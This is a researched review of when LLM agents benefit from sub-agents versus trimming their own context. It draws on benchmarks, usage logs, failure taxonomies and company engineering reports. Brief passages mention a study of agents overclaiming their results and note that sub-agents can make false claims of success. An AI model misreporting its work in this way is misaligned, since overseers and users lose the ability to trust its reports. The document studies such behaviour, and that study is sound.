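Ehrlich and Blackman compared their coding agent, Volt, with Claude Code on OOLONG, the benchmark that asks about a long document made up of many small items. Both used Claude Opus 4.6, with the smaller Haiku 4.5 available for simple jobs. Volt averaged 74.8 per cent and Claude Code 70.3 across inputs of 8,000 to a million tokens. Claude Code was slightly ahead at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, and Volt led by about 13 points at 512,000. These averages exclude tasks on which the model recognised the test data. Including those tasks reduces Volt's lead from 4.5 points to 2.3.

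The result provides little evidence about summaries that an agent can expand. Ehrlich and Blackman attribute Volt's advantage to a tool that sends each item to a separate model call and collects the answers outside the main context. Claude Code usually read the files in order or wrote its own scripts to split them. The test therefore compares two ways of processing a long list, and Volt's, which performed better, resembles delegation.

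| Method | What the top context holds | What is lost for good | Parallel work | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agents | Briefs and reports | Sub-agents' steps, unless saved | Yes | More instructions, briefs and reports |
| Compaction | A summary and recent messages | Details missing from the summary | No | Adds summaries and reprocessing |
| Context folding | The main thread and branch results | Branches' steps, unless saved | Not by itself | Adds branch results |
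| Recursive language model | The question, code and printed results | None of the input | If the code allows it | Depends on how much the code sends to models |
| LCM | Summaries, identifiers and recent messages | Old versions of very large files | Yes, for lists of items | Adds summaries and a call for each item |

### Sub-agents against self-trimming

The theory discussed earlier implies that an agent that resets its own context can gain the same benefit as one that hands off to a successor. Moonshot's tests of K2.5 on BrowseComp allow a rough check of this.

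| Kimi K2.5 on BrowseComp | Score |
|---|---|
| One agent, no trimming | 60.6% |
| One agent, discard-all | 74.9% |
| Manager with sub-agents | 78.4% |

Discarding old history gained 14.3 points without a second agent, which is 80 per cent of the swarm's 17.8-point gain. Both gains probably came partly from not running out of space, since K2.5's context window held 256,000 tokens. K3, with a window four times as large, gained less than a point from compaction on the same benchmark.

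The last 3.5 points may not be due to the sub-agents' separate contexts either. Kimi allowed the manager 15 steps and each sub-agent 100, so the swarm could do far more work in total. *Kimi K2.5* reports that the swarm was also more efficient than discard-all, but it measures efficiency in critical steps, which leave out most of the parallel work.

*SearchSwarm* compares its model with others of the same size that trim their own contexts. The closest rival, MiroThinker-1.7-mini, scored 67.9 per cent on BrowseComp and 72.3 per cent on BrowseComp-ZH, against 68.1 and 73.3 per cent for SearchSwarm. The near tie shows that a small model can reach this level without sub-agents, but it doesn't prove that the two methods are equally good, because the models had different training. *SearchSwarm* argues that the comparison is fair because its sub-agents are the same model in fresh contexts, which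 makes delegation another form of context management. This describes the method reasonably well, but a fair comparison also needs similar budgets.

None of these experiments gives sub-agents and a self-trimming agent the same total number of tokens. Hermes comes closest to showing how the token budget affects results, because its manager can also write a summary of its progress and continue in a fresh window. Li and colleagues changed one setting at a time and measured accuracy on the 238 competition problems. The second column below, calculated from those settings, gives the maximum number of contexts a run could use, counting each of the manager's windows separately.

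| Setting | Maximum contexts | Trained on examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sub-agents per round | 5 | 39.7% | 46.4% |
| Default: three per round, one window | 7 | 39.9% | 47.3% |
| Four sub-agents per round | 9 | 39.7% | 49.7% |
| Two windows for the manager | 14 | 44.3% | 52.2% |
| Three windows for the manager | 21 | 45.2% | 53.0% |
| Sub-agents with their own sub-agents | 43 | 40.8% | 55.6% |

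After reinforcement learning, accuracy rose with the maximum number of contexts, whether the extra contexts came from more sub-agents, more windows or a deeper hierarchy. More computation alone could explain that pattern. The model trained only on examples, by contrast, gained about five points from two extra windows but less than one from a second tier of sub-agents, even though the second tier allowed twice as many contexts. For that model, continuing from its own notes was the better use of extra computation, although each new window also let it start six more sub-agents.

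## Records of agents at work

Logs of everyday use show what agents do outside an experiment, including how long their contexts get and when they start sub-agents, but not how another design would have handled the same job. If sessions with sub-agents cost more or fail more often, for example, that may be because agents delegate on larger jobs. Public logs also tend to omit the conversation text to protect privacy, so readers can't check whether a brief was clear or a result correct.

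*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes a public log in which members of SyFI, a computer systems lab at the University of Washington, recorded their own daily use of Claude Code and Codex. The contexts were long. At the median step, the model reread about 119,000 tokens of earlier context and wrote 214 new ones. Rereading accounted for 59.5 per cent of the estimated cost, even though providers charge about a tenth of the normal input price for it.

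*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (Rong He, 2026) tests the case for delegation against a later version of this log and two other collections. The paper argues that the top agent in a hierarchy receives fewer findings than a single agent would gather, but is exposed to fewer errors.

### How many findings reach the top

A finding is one piece of information that a task needs, such as a retrieved fact or a test result. The paper assumes that an agent given b findings keeps each one with probability

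r(b) = C·b^(−d)

Under the law, an agent that reads N findings keeps each one with probability C·N^(−d). C is the chance of keeping a finding that arrives alone, and d sets how quickly that chance falls as findings accumulate, which is context dilution. A single agent that reads all N findings therefore keeps C·N^(1−d) of them on average.

Now suppose that ten sub-agents read ten findings each and report to a manager. A finding survives the sub-agent's report with probability C·10^(−d). The manager reads ten reports, so the finding survives the manager's summary with the same probability. Its chance of surviving both is C²·100^(−d). The two small losses from crowding multiply to exactly the loss that one agent suffers from reading all 100 findings, and the factor C now applies twice. For k tiers of equal width, the expected number of surviving findings is

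Y = C^k·N^(1−d)

One finding can't turn into more than one, so C is at most 1 and each added tier can only lower the total. A sub-agent may also misunderstand its brief. If μ is the chance that it understands, k tiers need k − 1 rounds of briefs, and the law becomes

Y = C^k·μ^(k−1)·N^(1−d)

This conclusion depends on the shape of the curve. The paper also considers agents that keep b/(1 + b/12) of b findings, which is nearly all of a small batch but never more than 12. With 81 findings, one such agent would keep about 10, while a manager with nine sub-agents would keep about 26. Delegation can therefore preserve more findings if agents handle small batches almost perfectly and large ones badly. Similarly, in Anchan and Sen's model of chains, a handoff helps only if failures rise with context length. Measurements are needed to show which curve real agents follow.

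### Where the constants come from

The estimate of d comes from 600 logs of a research agent that searched the web and chose which pages to open. For each of 98,768 search results, Rong He recorded how many results were already in the context when the new one arrived, and whether the agent ever opened it. The agent has more chances to open results that arrive early, so the analysis compares only results that had similar numbers of page openings after they arrived.

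When the agent had 6 to 12 openings still to make, it opened 11.5 per cent of the results that arrived with 5 to 15 others, and 3.0 per cent of those that arrived with 250 or more. The fitted value of d is 0.34 (95 per cent interval 0.30 to 0.38), and two other methods gave about 0.40. By one of these other methods, an agent that found four times as many sources used only 2.3 times as many.

Crowding may not be the only reason for the fall. An agent usually tries its most promising searches early, so later results may be less useful. The paper states that use falls steadily with crowding in every group, but in the two groups with the most openings to come, the share rises again beyond 250 results, in one of them from 10.1 to 14.1 per cent.

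To estimate C, the paper looks at what the same agent wrote immediately after each of 16,082 searches. A result counts as kept if the agent named the result's address or the distinctive words of its title in its next turn. In the 550 searches that returned a single result, the agent kept it 57.1 per cent of the time after a correction for chance matches, so C = 0.571, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.62.

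This is a poor proxy for what a sub-agent's report leaves out. It counts a result as lost even if the agent was right to ignore it. An ignored result also stays in the agent's context, where a later turn can use it, whereas a manager never sees what a report omits. If reports kept 95 per cent of what the manager needed, an extra tier would lower the number of findings by 11 per cent, not by the 46 per cent the paper calculates.

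The search steps also gave a second value for the crowding exponent. When a search returned between 5 and 41 results, the agent named about a third of them regardless of the number, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.13. Rong He concludes that information is lost as the context fills rather than when it arrives, and uses 0.34 in the law. But a sub-agent's report is a different kind of thing from a search result, and Rong He acknowledges that using one pair of constants for every tier is an idealisation.

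The third constant, μ, comes from 1,012 logs in which annotators had marked failures between agents. Let h be the number of handoffs in a log, q the chance that any one of them goes wrong, and α a baseline rate for the software framework that ran the agents. The chance that a log contains such a failure is

1 − (1 − α)(1 − q)^h

The fit gives q = 0.061, so μ = 0.939 and about one brief in sixteen is misunderstood. Nearly all the evidence for q comes from one framework, Magentic, because the number of handoffs barely varies in most of the others. Failed runs may also produce more handoffs as agents repeat their work, which would make each handoff look riskier than it is. The law counts a misunderstood brief as a complete failure, though the sub-agent may still return something useful.

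### Errors in the manager's context

The paper's argument for hierarchies concerns the top agent's context, which lasts for the whole task. A sub-agent's context disappears when it finishes, along with any error that did not get into its report. With k tiers, the top agent reads N^(1/k) items instead of N. If each item has probability ε of being wrong, the chance that none is wrong is

(1 − ε)^(N^(1/k))

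For 100 findings and a 2 per cent error rate, the measured constants give the following results.

| Tiers | Findings that survive | Chance of an error-free top context | Findings × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9 | 13% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 82% | 5.2 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 91% | 3.1 |

Two tiers deliver about half as many findings as one but do best on the combined measure in the last column. In general, the best number of tiers is close to the k that solves

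ε·N^(1/k)·ln N / k² = ln(1/(Cμ))

The best number of tiers grows very slowly with the number of findings. At the same error rate, two tiers are best for 100 findings, three for 10,000 and four for a million. Even if the constants are somewhat wrong, the model does not support using deep hierarchies for tasks of ordinary size.

The last column treats a context with any error as worthless. That suits a ledger, where one wrong balance makes all the later ones wrong, but in a literature survey a wrong date usually affects only the sentence that uses it. If each error removed only the finding it affected, every design would lose the same 2 per cent and a single agent would do best. Rong He accepts that the measure is too harsh and suggests a graded version.

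The formula also treats a whole report as one item, no more likely to be wrong than a single search result. By the paper's own law, each of the ten reports would contain about 2.6 findings. If each of those 26 findings had a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, the top context would be free of errors 59 per cent of the time, rather than the 82 per cent the formula gives. Two tiers would still do better than one on the combined measure, but by a smaller margin. The formula also leaves out errors that sub-agents can introduce themselves, such as false claims of success.

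### The cost of a second tier

An agent rereads its context at every turn, so if the context only grew, total input over a long session would rise roughly with the square of the number of turns. In 6,567 Claude Code and Codex sessions, total input rose with the number of turns to the power 1.39. Rong He attributes the slower growth to compaction.

Compaction is probably only part of the explanation, because Zhu and colleagues found it in just 9.7 per cent of sessions in the earlier version of the log. The agent's standing instructions also matter, since they add the same number of tokens to the input on every turn. Suppose a session starts with 20,000 tokens and grows by 1,800 a turn, close to the average growth in the log. Around the 22nd turn, its total input would be rising as about the 1.5 power of the number of turns, even without compaction.

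The paper uses the measured exponent to compare designs that use the same number of tokens. It includes the overhead of delegation, based on 2,546 calls to sub-agents in which briefs averaged 2,640 characters and reports averaged 5,054. Splitting the work keeps each context short, so a manager with sub-agents can gather more findings with the same tokens. With the tokens that one agent uses to gather 403 findings, a manager with about 32 sub-agents could gather about 1,040. The extra tier then loses enough of them that both designs deliver about 30. With enough tokens for one agent to gather more than 403 findings, the manager delivers more than the single agent.

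The comparison assumes there is always more worth finding. If a task has exactly 403 findings, the model predicts that two tiers would use about a third of the tokens and deliver about 16 findings instead of 30. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many findings the answer needs.

In paired runs, sub-agents increased token use instead of producing the predicted saving. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, gave 354 programming tasks to Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code, once with sub-agents available and once without. With sub-agents, the three products used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens, and each ran more shell commands on every benchmark. The prediction holds the amount of work constant, but in practice sub-agents explore and test more than a single agent does, and this outweighs the saving from shorter contexts.

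### How often coding agents delegate

Rong He found that agents started a sub-agent in 563 (7.8 per cent) of 7,244 sessions with at least one tool call. When agents delegated, they started a single sub-agent about three-quarters of the time, and no sub-agent started another. According to the cost model, between 0.7 and 11.3 per cent of the sessions were large enough for delegation to be worthwhile, depending on the measured values used. Without the cost term, the model would select at least two tiers in 70.1 per cent of sessions.

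The observed rate of 7.8 per cent falls within the predicted range, but the range is wide and the sessions are a narrow sample. The paper calls them production sessions, but their totals of 8,058 sessions and 743,819 tool calls exactly match those on the website of SyFI's *TraceLab*, which lists 52 users. The rate therefore describes the habits of a small group of researchers between September 2025 and July 2026.

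The figure is very different in a larger collection, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories. The agent delegated at least one task to a sub-agent in 48 per cent of the Claude Code sessions.

Differences between the products explain little of this gap. About a third of SyFI's sessions used Codex, which for at least part of the period started sub-agents only on request. But even if all 563 delegating sessions had used Claude Code, at most 12.5 per cent of Claude Code sessions would have delegated.

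Differences in the sessions may explain more. The median session in the earlier version of SyFI's log consists of a single request. *SWE-chat* includes only developers who chose to publish their logs, and it misses sessions whose output they abandoned. About 16 per cent of its sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool. Baumann and colleagues also group the tool calls that start sub-agents with calls that create and update a task list. If the 48 per cent uses the same grouping, it is too high.

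Benchmarks show how much the rate of starting sub-agents depends on the model. *SWE Atlas* and *APEX-Accounting* record this rate on set tasks, as does *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a study of exaggerated claims by agents. That study's prompts neither required nor prohibited sub-agents.

| Benchmark | Work | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE Atlas* (2026) | Questions about a codebase | 0.3% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 98.9% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
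| *APEX-Accounting* (2026) | Accounting | 12–13% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B) | 89% (Claude Fable 5) |
| *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* | Short briefs on large sets of files, and other reviews | 0% (Claude Opus 5, Codex, Gemini CLI) | 74% (GLM-5.3) |

Models from the same company can differ in how often they delegate as much as models from rival companies do. Claude Opus 4.6 delegated in 96.5 per cent of runs on the codebase questions. On the reviews, the later Opus 5 never delegated, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 61 of 100 runs. *APEX-Accounting* compares two harnesses and finds that the models that delegated most did not gain the most from the harness with sub-agents. It attributes heavy delegation to a model's preference, not to better results.

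Models also differ in what they delegate. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) ran four models in Claude Code and found that some had sub-agents write code and others did not. Grok 4.6 started three sub-agents when the prompt named the tool, used them only to explore, and gained nothing. An average delegation rate for "coding agents" therefore means little without knowing the model, the harness and the kind of job.

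### When they delegate

If managers delegate to protect their contexts, they should become more likely to start a sub-agent as the context fills. Rong He tested this on SyFI's log, and two simple comparisons gave misleading answers. Sessions with more tool calls were more likely to include delegation, but the count included the sub-agents' own calls. Counting only the calls before the first delegation reversed the result, because a session that delegated early, for example at its third turn, was then counted as short.

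The better test estimates the odds that an agent delegates at a given turn, using only what happened before that turn. It covers every turn up to the first delegation, 502,718 in all. Doubling the amount of tool output in the session so far lowered the odds by about 3 per cent, while doubling the number of turns lowered them by about a third. Agents in this log mostly delegated near the start of a session or not at all, and a filling context did not lead them to start delegating.

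Part of the decline over time may be only apparent, because some agents and users never delegate, and their sessions make up a growing share of those still running without a sub-agent. The log also can't show how often the user asked for a sub-agent in the first message. Delegation does seem to have some link with long contexts. Among sessions with 40 to 160 tool results, 20.7 per cent of those with a compaction included delegation, compared with 8.7 per cent of the rest. The reported figures don't show whether the compaction or the delegation came first.

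Li and colleagues found early delegation in only one of the three products they studied. Codex started its first sub-agent after a median of 4 per cent of the run, compared with 22 per cent for Claude Code and 26 per cent for Kimi Code. Claude Code writes a script for its sub-agents and Kimi Code prepares a whole batch, so both have to explore and plan first.

Agents also used more sub-agents on harder tasks, with an average of 6.7 on easy tasks and 15.8 on hard ones. One benchmark of very long jobs accounted for 63 per cent of the sub-agents on hard tasks. The increase is compatible with the result from SyFI's log, because an agent can judge the size of a job from the request and a quick look at the files, before its context fills.

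The flat hierarchies in SyFI's log may already be out of date. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends dynamic workflows, in which a script coordinates the agents, for jobs that need dozens to hundreds of agents. When Li and colleagues turned this feature on, Claude Code created an average of 134 sub-agents per hard task in the benchmark of very long jobs.

### The same tasks with and without sub-agents

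Unlike ordinary logs, the paired runs also allow a comparison of results with and without sub-agents. The table shows how many percentage points sub-agents added to the average share of tests passed. The benchmarks are ordered from single repairs at the top to the largest programming jobs at the bottom.

| Benchmark | Work | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair one issue | −0.6 | −11.9 | −15.3 |
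| RepoZero | Rebuild a package in another language | −0.3 | −23.4 | −1.2 |
| NL2Repo | Build a repository from a description | +2.6 | +3.8 | −6.6 |
| ProgramBench | Rebuild a command-line program | +4.8 | −1.3 | +0.2 |
| LoopsBench | Long series of dependent changes | +6.0 | +2.9 | +4.1 |

The longest jobs were the only ones on which sub-agents helped all three products, as one would expect if small contexts help with long work. However, the benchmarks differ in much more than length, and LoopsBench contributed only 28 tasks. Claude Code fully solved two of these without sub-agents and six with them, a rise from 7.1 to 21.4 per cent. The runs with sub-agents also used far more tokens, so extra computation may explain some of the gains. Across all the tasks, Claude Code and Kimi Code fully solved significantly fewer with sub-agents, and the small rise for Codex could be due to chance.

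Working in parallel usually did not save time. Average running time rose with sub-agents in 14 of the 15 combinations of product and benchmark. Of the 366 cases that a product solved both with and without sub-agents, the run with sub-agents finished sooner in 102.

One run failed despite a sensible division of work. Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a program for processing biological sequences. The manager wrote the shared code and, after 17.5 minutes, assigned 22 commands to 20 sub-agents. It then waited for all of them to finish, assuming they could run for two hours. Only two had reported back when time ran out. Five others had saved usable files, but the manager never checked or tested them, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests. A manager that collected results as they arrived could have noticed that a central command was missing.

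### Labelled failures

Researchers can learn more from logs by reading them and labelling what went wrong. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) did this for seven frameworks in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. Experts read 150 logs and refined a list of failures until independent annotators applied it consistently. The final list, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), has 14 kinds of failure in three categories. A language model then labelled more than 1,600 logs, which Rong He used to estimate μ.

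| Category | Example | Share of all failures | Logs with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | An agent repeats a step or doesn't know when to stop | 44.2% | 58.1% |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent ignores what another has told it | 32.3% | 53.3% |
| Checking the result | Nobody tests the work, or the test is inadequate | 23.5% | 55.2% |

The shares of all failures are from Cemri and colleagues, and the last column is Rong He's count from the larger collection. About three-quarters of the logs contained at least one failure, and a log can contain several kinds. Many failures fall under system design, so better messages between agents would not prevent them.

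These rates describe an older kind of system. MetaGPT and ChatDev, which supplied nearly half of the logs, date from 2023 and give agents fixed roles in an imaginary software company. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3. A current manager chooses when to delegate and what to put in each brief, so the rates may not apply to it. MAST's categories are less dated than the rates. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) finds that MAST is still a strong baseline, but argues that developers should derive failure labels from their own system's logs, because a general list can't cover the tools and roles specific to each system.

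Li and colleagues listed coordination failures in current coding agents. Two people independently labelled each of the 1,062 runs with sub-agents and compared it with the same product's run without them. They found 804 coordination failures across 650 of the runs.

| Failure | Share of the 804 failures |
|---|---|
| So many sub-agents that the budget ran out | 19.2% |
| Sub-agents stopped too early | 15.9% |
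| An agent overwrote a deliverable | 14.9% |
| Nobody took over after a sub-agent failed | 5.2% |
| Two agents changed the same file | 5.2% |
| The brief left out requirements | 2.9% |
| Nobody verified that the whole job was complete | 2.2% |
| A handoff lost information | 0.1% |

In another 1.7 per cent, the manager left a necessary part unassigned. In one case, Kimi Code divided a software package among five sub-agents but left out the core module, and the package passed none of its tests.

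Incomplete briefs and lossy handoffs account for only 24 of the 804 failures, which is hard to reconcile with a law in which every extra tier loses almost half of the findings. Programming may be less prone to these losses, since sub-agents write their code into a shared folder and the manager can open the files instead of relying on reports. The labels may also miss some losses, because an annotator can spot an overwritten file more easily than a fact that a report never mentioned. Time limits probably raised the share of runs that exhausted their budgets. Still, for sub-agents that write code together, these records suggest that timing and shared files cause more failures than the wording of briefs and reports.

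## Reports from companies that build these systems

Companies that build agents often publish accounts of how they built them. These accounts describe complete systems doing real work, and they report failures that an experimenter might not think to test for, along with the changes engineers made in response. But they rarely include controlled comparisons, and the companies keep most of the data private.

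These companies also have something to sell. Anthropic charges by the token, so it earns more when its customers run many agents. Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, argued against teams of agents when Devin worked alone, and in favour of some kinds of team once Devin could manage other agents. The companies' reports are most convincing where they include something that does not help sales.

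### Anthropic's Research feature

In June 2025, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described a feature that lets Claude research a question on the web and in a user's files. The manager plans the research and saves the plan outside its context, because the system truncates the context at 200,000 tokens. It starts sub-agents that search in parallel, reads their findings and decides whether to start more. At the end, a separate agent adds the citations.

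On an internal Anthropic test, Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents scored 90.2 per cent higher than Opus 4 alone. This is a relative gain, and Anthropic does not give the two scores. If the highest possible score was 100 per cent, the single agent can't have scored above 53 per cent. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. Sub-agents could look up different companies at the same time, while the single agent ran its searches one after another and failed.

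Much of the gain probably comes from extra computation. Anthropic attributes the success of multi-agent systems mainly to the number of tokens they can use on a question. In its data, single agents used about 4 times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, the number of tokens used explained 80 per cent of the variance in performance. Together with the number of tool calls and the choice of model, it explained 95 per cent.

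These figures do not show how much a single agent would have gained from the same number of tokens. They come from a different test, and Anthropic does not say which runs it compared. A single agent using four times as many tokens would also soon have filled its window unless it trimmed its context. Kimi K2.5 later achieved 80 per cent of its swarm's gain on BrowseComp just by discarding old history. Anthropic reports no comparison with a single agent that clears its context and continues.

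Willison, who had been sceptical of multi-agent systems until he read Anthropic's account, thought the main benefit was getting around the 200,000-token context limit. Some current models have context windows of a million tokens, so fewer research tasks now reach the limit.

The early versions failed in ways that Anthropic mostly repaired by changing the agents' instructions.

| Failure | Repair |
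|---|---|
| The manager started 50 sub-agents for a simple question | Rules that match the number of agents and tool calls to the question |
| Sub-agents misread their tasks or repeated each other's searches | Briefs that state the objective, the output format, the tools and sources to use, and the limits of the task |
| Agents wrote long, specific search queries that found little | Advice to start with short, broad queries and then narrow them |
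| Agents preferred low-quality sites written to rank well in searches | Advice on judging sources |
| Poor descriptions led agents to misuse tools | An agent that tried each faulty tool dozens of times and rewrote its description |

In the second failure, the manager gave its sub-agents briefs that were too short, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". In one case, a sub-agent investigated the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. The brief allowed all three investigations. Only the manager could have prevented the overlap, because the sub-agents had no information about one another.

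The rules on effort allow one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four sub-agents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten sub-agents for complex research. Anthropic added these rules because the agents were bad at judging how much work a question needed.

Anthropic measured the effect of only one of these repairs. Agents using the rewritten tool descriptions finished their tasks in 40 per cent less time. Anthropic does not report how much the better briefs raised scores, but it notes that early changes to a prompt can have very large effects. The 90.2 per cent figure may therefore depend partly on how much effort went into the prompts for each design.

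Running three to five sub-agents at once, each making several tool calls in parallel, cut research time on complex questions by up to 90 per cent compared with an earlier version of the system that searched in sequence. The manager still had to wait for every sub-agent in a batch to finish, and couldn't redirect one that had gone off course.

Anthropic is more cautious in its later guidance for developers, *Building multi-agent systems*. It reports that multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, and often take longer because they do much more work in total. Anthropic has also seen teams spend months on elaborate designs, only to find that a better prompt for one agent worked as well. This evidence is useful because Anthropic would earn more from the elaborate designs.

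The guidance recommends a sub-agent when a subtask produces more than about 1,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the main task, and when the manager can clearly specify what to extract. For example, if a customer-support agent needs an order's status and date while it diagnoses a technical fault, a sub-agent can read the 2,000 tokens of order history and return 50 to 100.

### Cognition's principles and later products

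Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, published *Don't Build Multi-Agents* the day before Anthropic published its account of the Research feature. *Context Engineering* (2025) quotes Yan's two principles. The first is that agents should share their full traces, the whole record of what each has read and done, and not just individual messages. The second is that actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions lead to bad results.

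*Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), which reports a session with Yan, uses the example of building a copy of the game Flappy Bird to illustrate the problem. One sub-agent is assigned the background, with green pipes for the bird to fly between, and another is assigned the bird. The first produces scenery that looks like a Mario game, and the second produces a bird from a different game. Neither sub-agent disobeyed its instructions, but the parts don't match.

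Yan's first remedy is to show each sub-agent everything the manager has seen. This would prevent some misunderstandings, for example about which game the user meant. But two sub-agents working at the same time still can't see each other's choices, so they may pick different styles or programming interfaces, or write the same code twice. He therefore recommends running them in sequence, so that the second starts with a full record of what the first did.

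This solution gives up the small contexts that are the usual reason for delegating. If every agent reads the full record, the last one has almost as much in its context as a single agent would. Yan acknowledges that long tasks then outgrow the window. Cognition trained a model to compress the history, which brings back the risks of compaction. Yan warns that such a model takes considerable work to get right and may not be worth it for everyone.

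The example is also only an illustration, and Yan doesn't measure how often such conflicts occur. A better brief could have specified the visual style, but Yan argues that ordinary work involves many small decisions like this, and that a manager can't list them all beforehand.

Yan made an exception for sub-agents that only read. In 2025, Claude Code and another programming agent, OpenCode, mostly used sub-agents for jobs such as finding files and checking imports. Some code editors also had a strong model describe a change in words and a cheaper model apply it to the file. Yan attributed many faulty edits to descriptions that left out a detail the cheaper model needed.

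Cognition has since built several systems with more than one agent. Its *Devin can now Manage Devins* (March 2026) introduced a coordinator that divides a job among other Devins, each with its own virtual machine. Cognition justifies this design with the usual argument for small contexts. The coordinator can send corrections to a managed Devin while it works and read its full record afterwards, so the coordinator doesn't have to rely on the final report.

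The suggested uses are easy to split into separate tasks. They include checking every page of a website in a new colour scheme, replacing one icon library with another, and auditing software packages for security problems, ten at a time. A managed Devin can usually check one page without using what the others have found.

Cognition's new position, summarised in April 2026, is that a narrower class of multi-agent systems now works, in which extra agents "contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded". Several agents may read, advise or review, but only one changes the work. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) describes in detail the three arrangements that Cognition uses.

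The first is a reviewer, a separate agent that checks each change Devin proposes to a program. It finds an average of two bugs per change, about 58 per cent of them severe. The reviewer doesn't see the coding agent's history or the specification. It has to work out from the code what the change is for, so it may question an insecure design that the user asked for. The coding agent, which knows the user's instructions, decides which of the reported bugs to fix.

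This is the opposite of sharing full traces. Cognition argues that the reviewer does better with a short context and without the coding agent's assumptions. The figures can't confirm this explanation, because they don't include a reviewer with the full history or a coding agent asked to check its own work a second time. They also don't show how many of the reported bugs were false alarms. A reviewer without the specification can't tell whether the code does what the user wanted, so the coding agent or a test still has to check that.

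The second arrangement pairs a small, fast model with a larger one that it can query for help. Cognition first tried this with its own SWE-1.5 as the main model and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the adviser. The arrangement saved money and time, but SWE-1.5 was not good enough at identifying when it needed help or at writing the right questions. Sending the adviser the whole history with a broad question, such as what to do next, worked better than sending extracts. The arrangement was more successful with two strong models, each handling the jobs it did best.

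Cognition later reversed the roles. It says that in Devin Fusion, a frontier model makes the plan and gives well-defined subtasks to a cheaper "sidekick", which also fetches information and skims sources. The stronger model therefore decides whether to delegate. According to eesel AI's *Devin Fusion*, the sidekick keeps its own context throughout the task, so it doesn't have to relearn the project for each subtask. But its context also grows, unlike that of a sub-agent that starts afresh. In October 2026, Cognition was still adding models that could serve as the sidekick.

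The third arrangement is the manager with managed Devins, which can handle week-long projects that involve many separate changes. Several agents write at the same time, so Cognition's rule applies only in a weaker form, in which each agent controls its own piece and the coordinator resolves any conflicts. Cognition says that a managed Devin may still discover something that should change what the others are doing, without the others learning of it in time.

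*The Age of Async Agents*, Latent Space's 2026 interview with Yan and the developer Cole Murray, reports that when Cognition let any Devin message any other, the result was "a really chaotic world". Cognition still found it most practical to have one Devin divide the work among others in relative isolation. The interview gives no success rates, but Cognition had built both designs and had no obvious commercial reason to prefer the simpler one.

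### A status check that filled the manager's context

In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026), an engineer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, describes one session with Claude Code. Four sub-agents were changing different parts of a program when the manager suggested checking on them, and Garg agreed. The tool returned a sub-agent's entire transcript, with tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning and tool output, instead of a short status update. The same thing happened on a second check.

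The sub-agents had kept this material out of the manager's context until then, but once it was there, it stayed for the rest of the session. Garg distinguishes between tokens, which are paid for once, and context, which affects every later decision. But context also adds to the bill, because the model rereads it on every turn. If a transcript of 30,000 tokens stays in the context for 40 more turns, the model rereads 1.2 million tokens. With stored text billed at a tenth of the normal price, that costs as much as 120,000 new tokens.

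Garg had asked the manager to assess its own delegation, and it answered that the status checks had used more tokens than the sub-agents' duplicated work. Garg treats this ranking as unproven because he had no record of the tokens used by each call. He also did not measure whether the manager's later decisions got worse. The session does establish that a sub-agent's fresh context protects the manager only if the tools for monitoring the sub-agent return short answers.

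Two of the sub-agents had also repeated each other's preparation. Their tasks and files were different, but both needed to understand the same architecture, testing conventions and surrounding code. Garg proposes a rule, which he calls cognitive locality, that tasks needing the same understanding should usually stay with one agent. The manager should divide work according to what an agent has to know rather than the number of tasks.

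The rule involves a trade-off between total tokens and the size of the largest context. Suppose two tasks both require reading the same u tokens, and each adds w tokens of its own. Two agents use 2u + 2w tokens in total, with u + w in each context. One agent doing both tasks uses u + 2w, all in one context. Merging the tasks therefore saves u tokens but makes the largest context w tokens longer. The numbers below are invented.

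| Shared reading | Separate work per task | Total, two agents | Total, one agent | Peak, two agents | Peak, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 60,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 |
| 10,000 | 60,000 | 140,000 | 130,000 | 70,000 | 130,000 |

In the first case, merging saves 40 per cent of the tokens and hardly lengthens the context, but in the second it saves few tokens and nearly doubles the peak context length. Merging can also prevent incompatible changes, a benefit the table doesn't include, because two agents that study the same code separately may understand it differently.

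Garg turned the lessons into standing instructions for the manager:

- Start two to four sub-agents at a time, and before starting more, consider whether some of the tasks belong together.
- Do not fetch a transcript to answer a simple question about progress.
- Do not let sub-agents that run at the same time use commands that affect the whole code repository.
- Treat tasks that involve the same files as candidates for merging.

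The third instruction came from a near miss. While other sub-agents were still writing to the project, one used a command that temporarily removes unsaved changes from it. Nothing broke, but the command could have removed the others' work too. Cognition's separate virtual machines prevent this kind of accident, although someone still has to combine the results.

These instructions might not have prevented the duplicated preparation. There were four sub-agents, within the recommended number, and the two that overlapped worked on different files. A manager would have had to notice that both tasks needed the same knowledge, which is harder to see than a shared file name. Garg presents the limits as a sample, tuned to his own work with Claude Sonnet 5.

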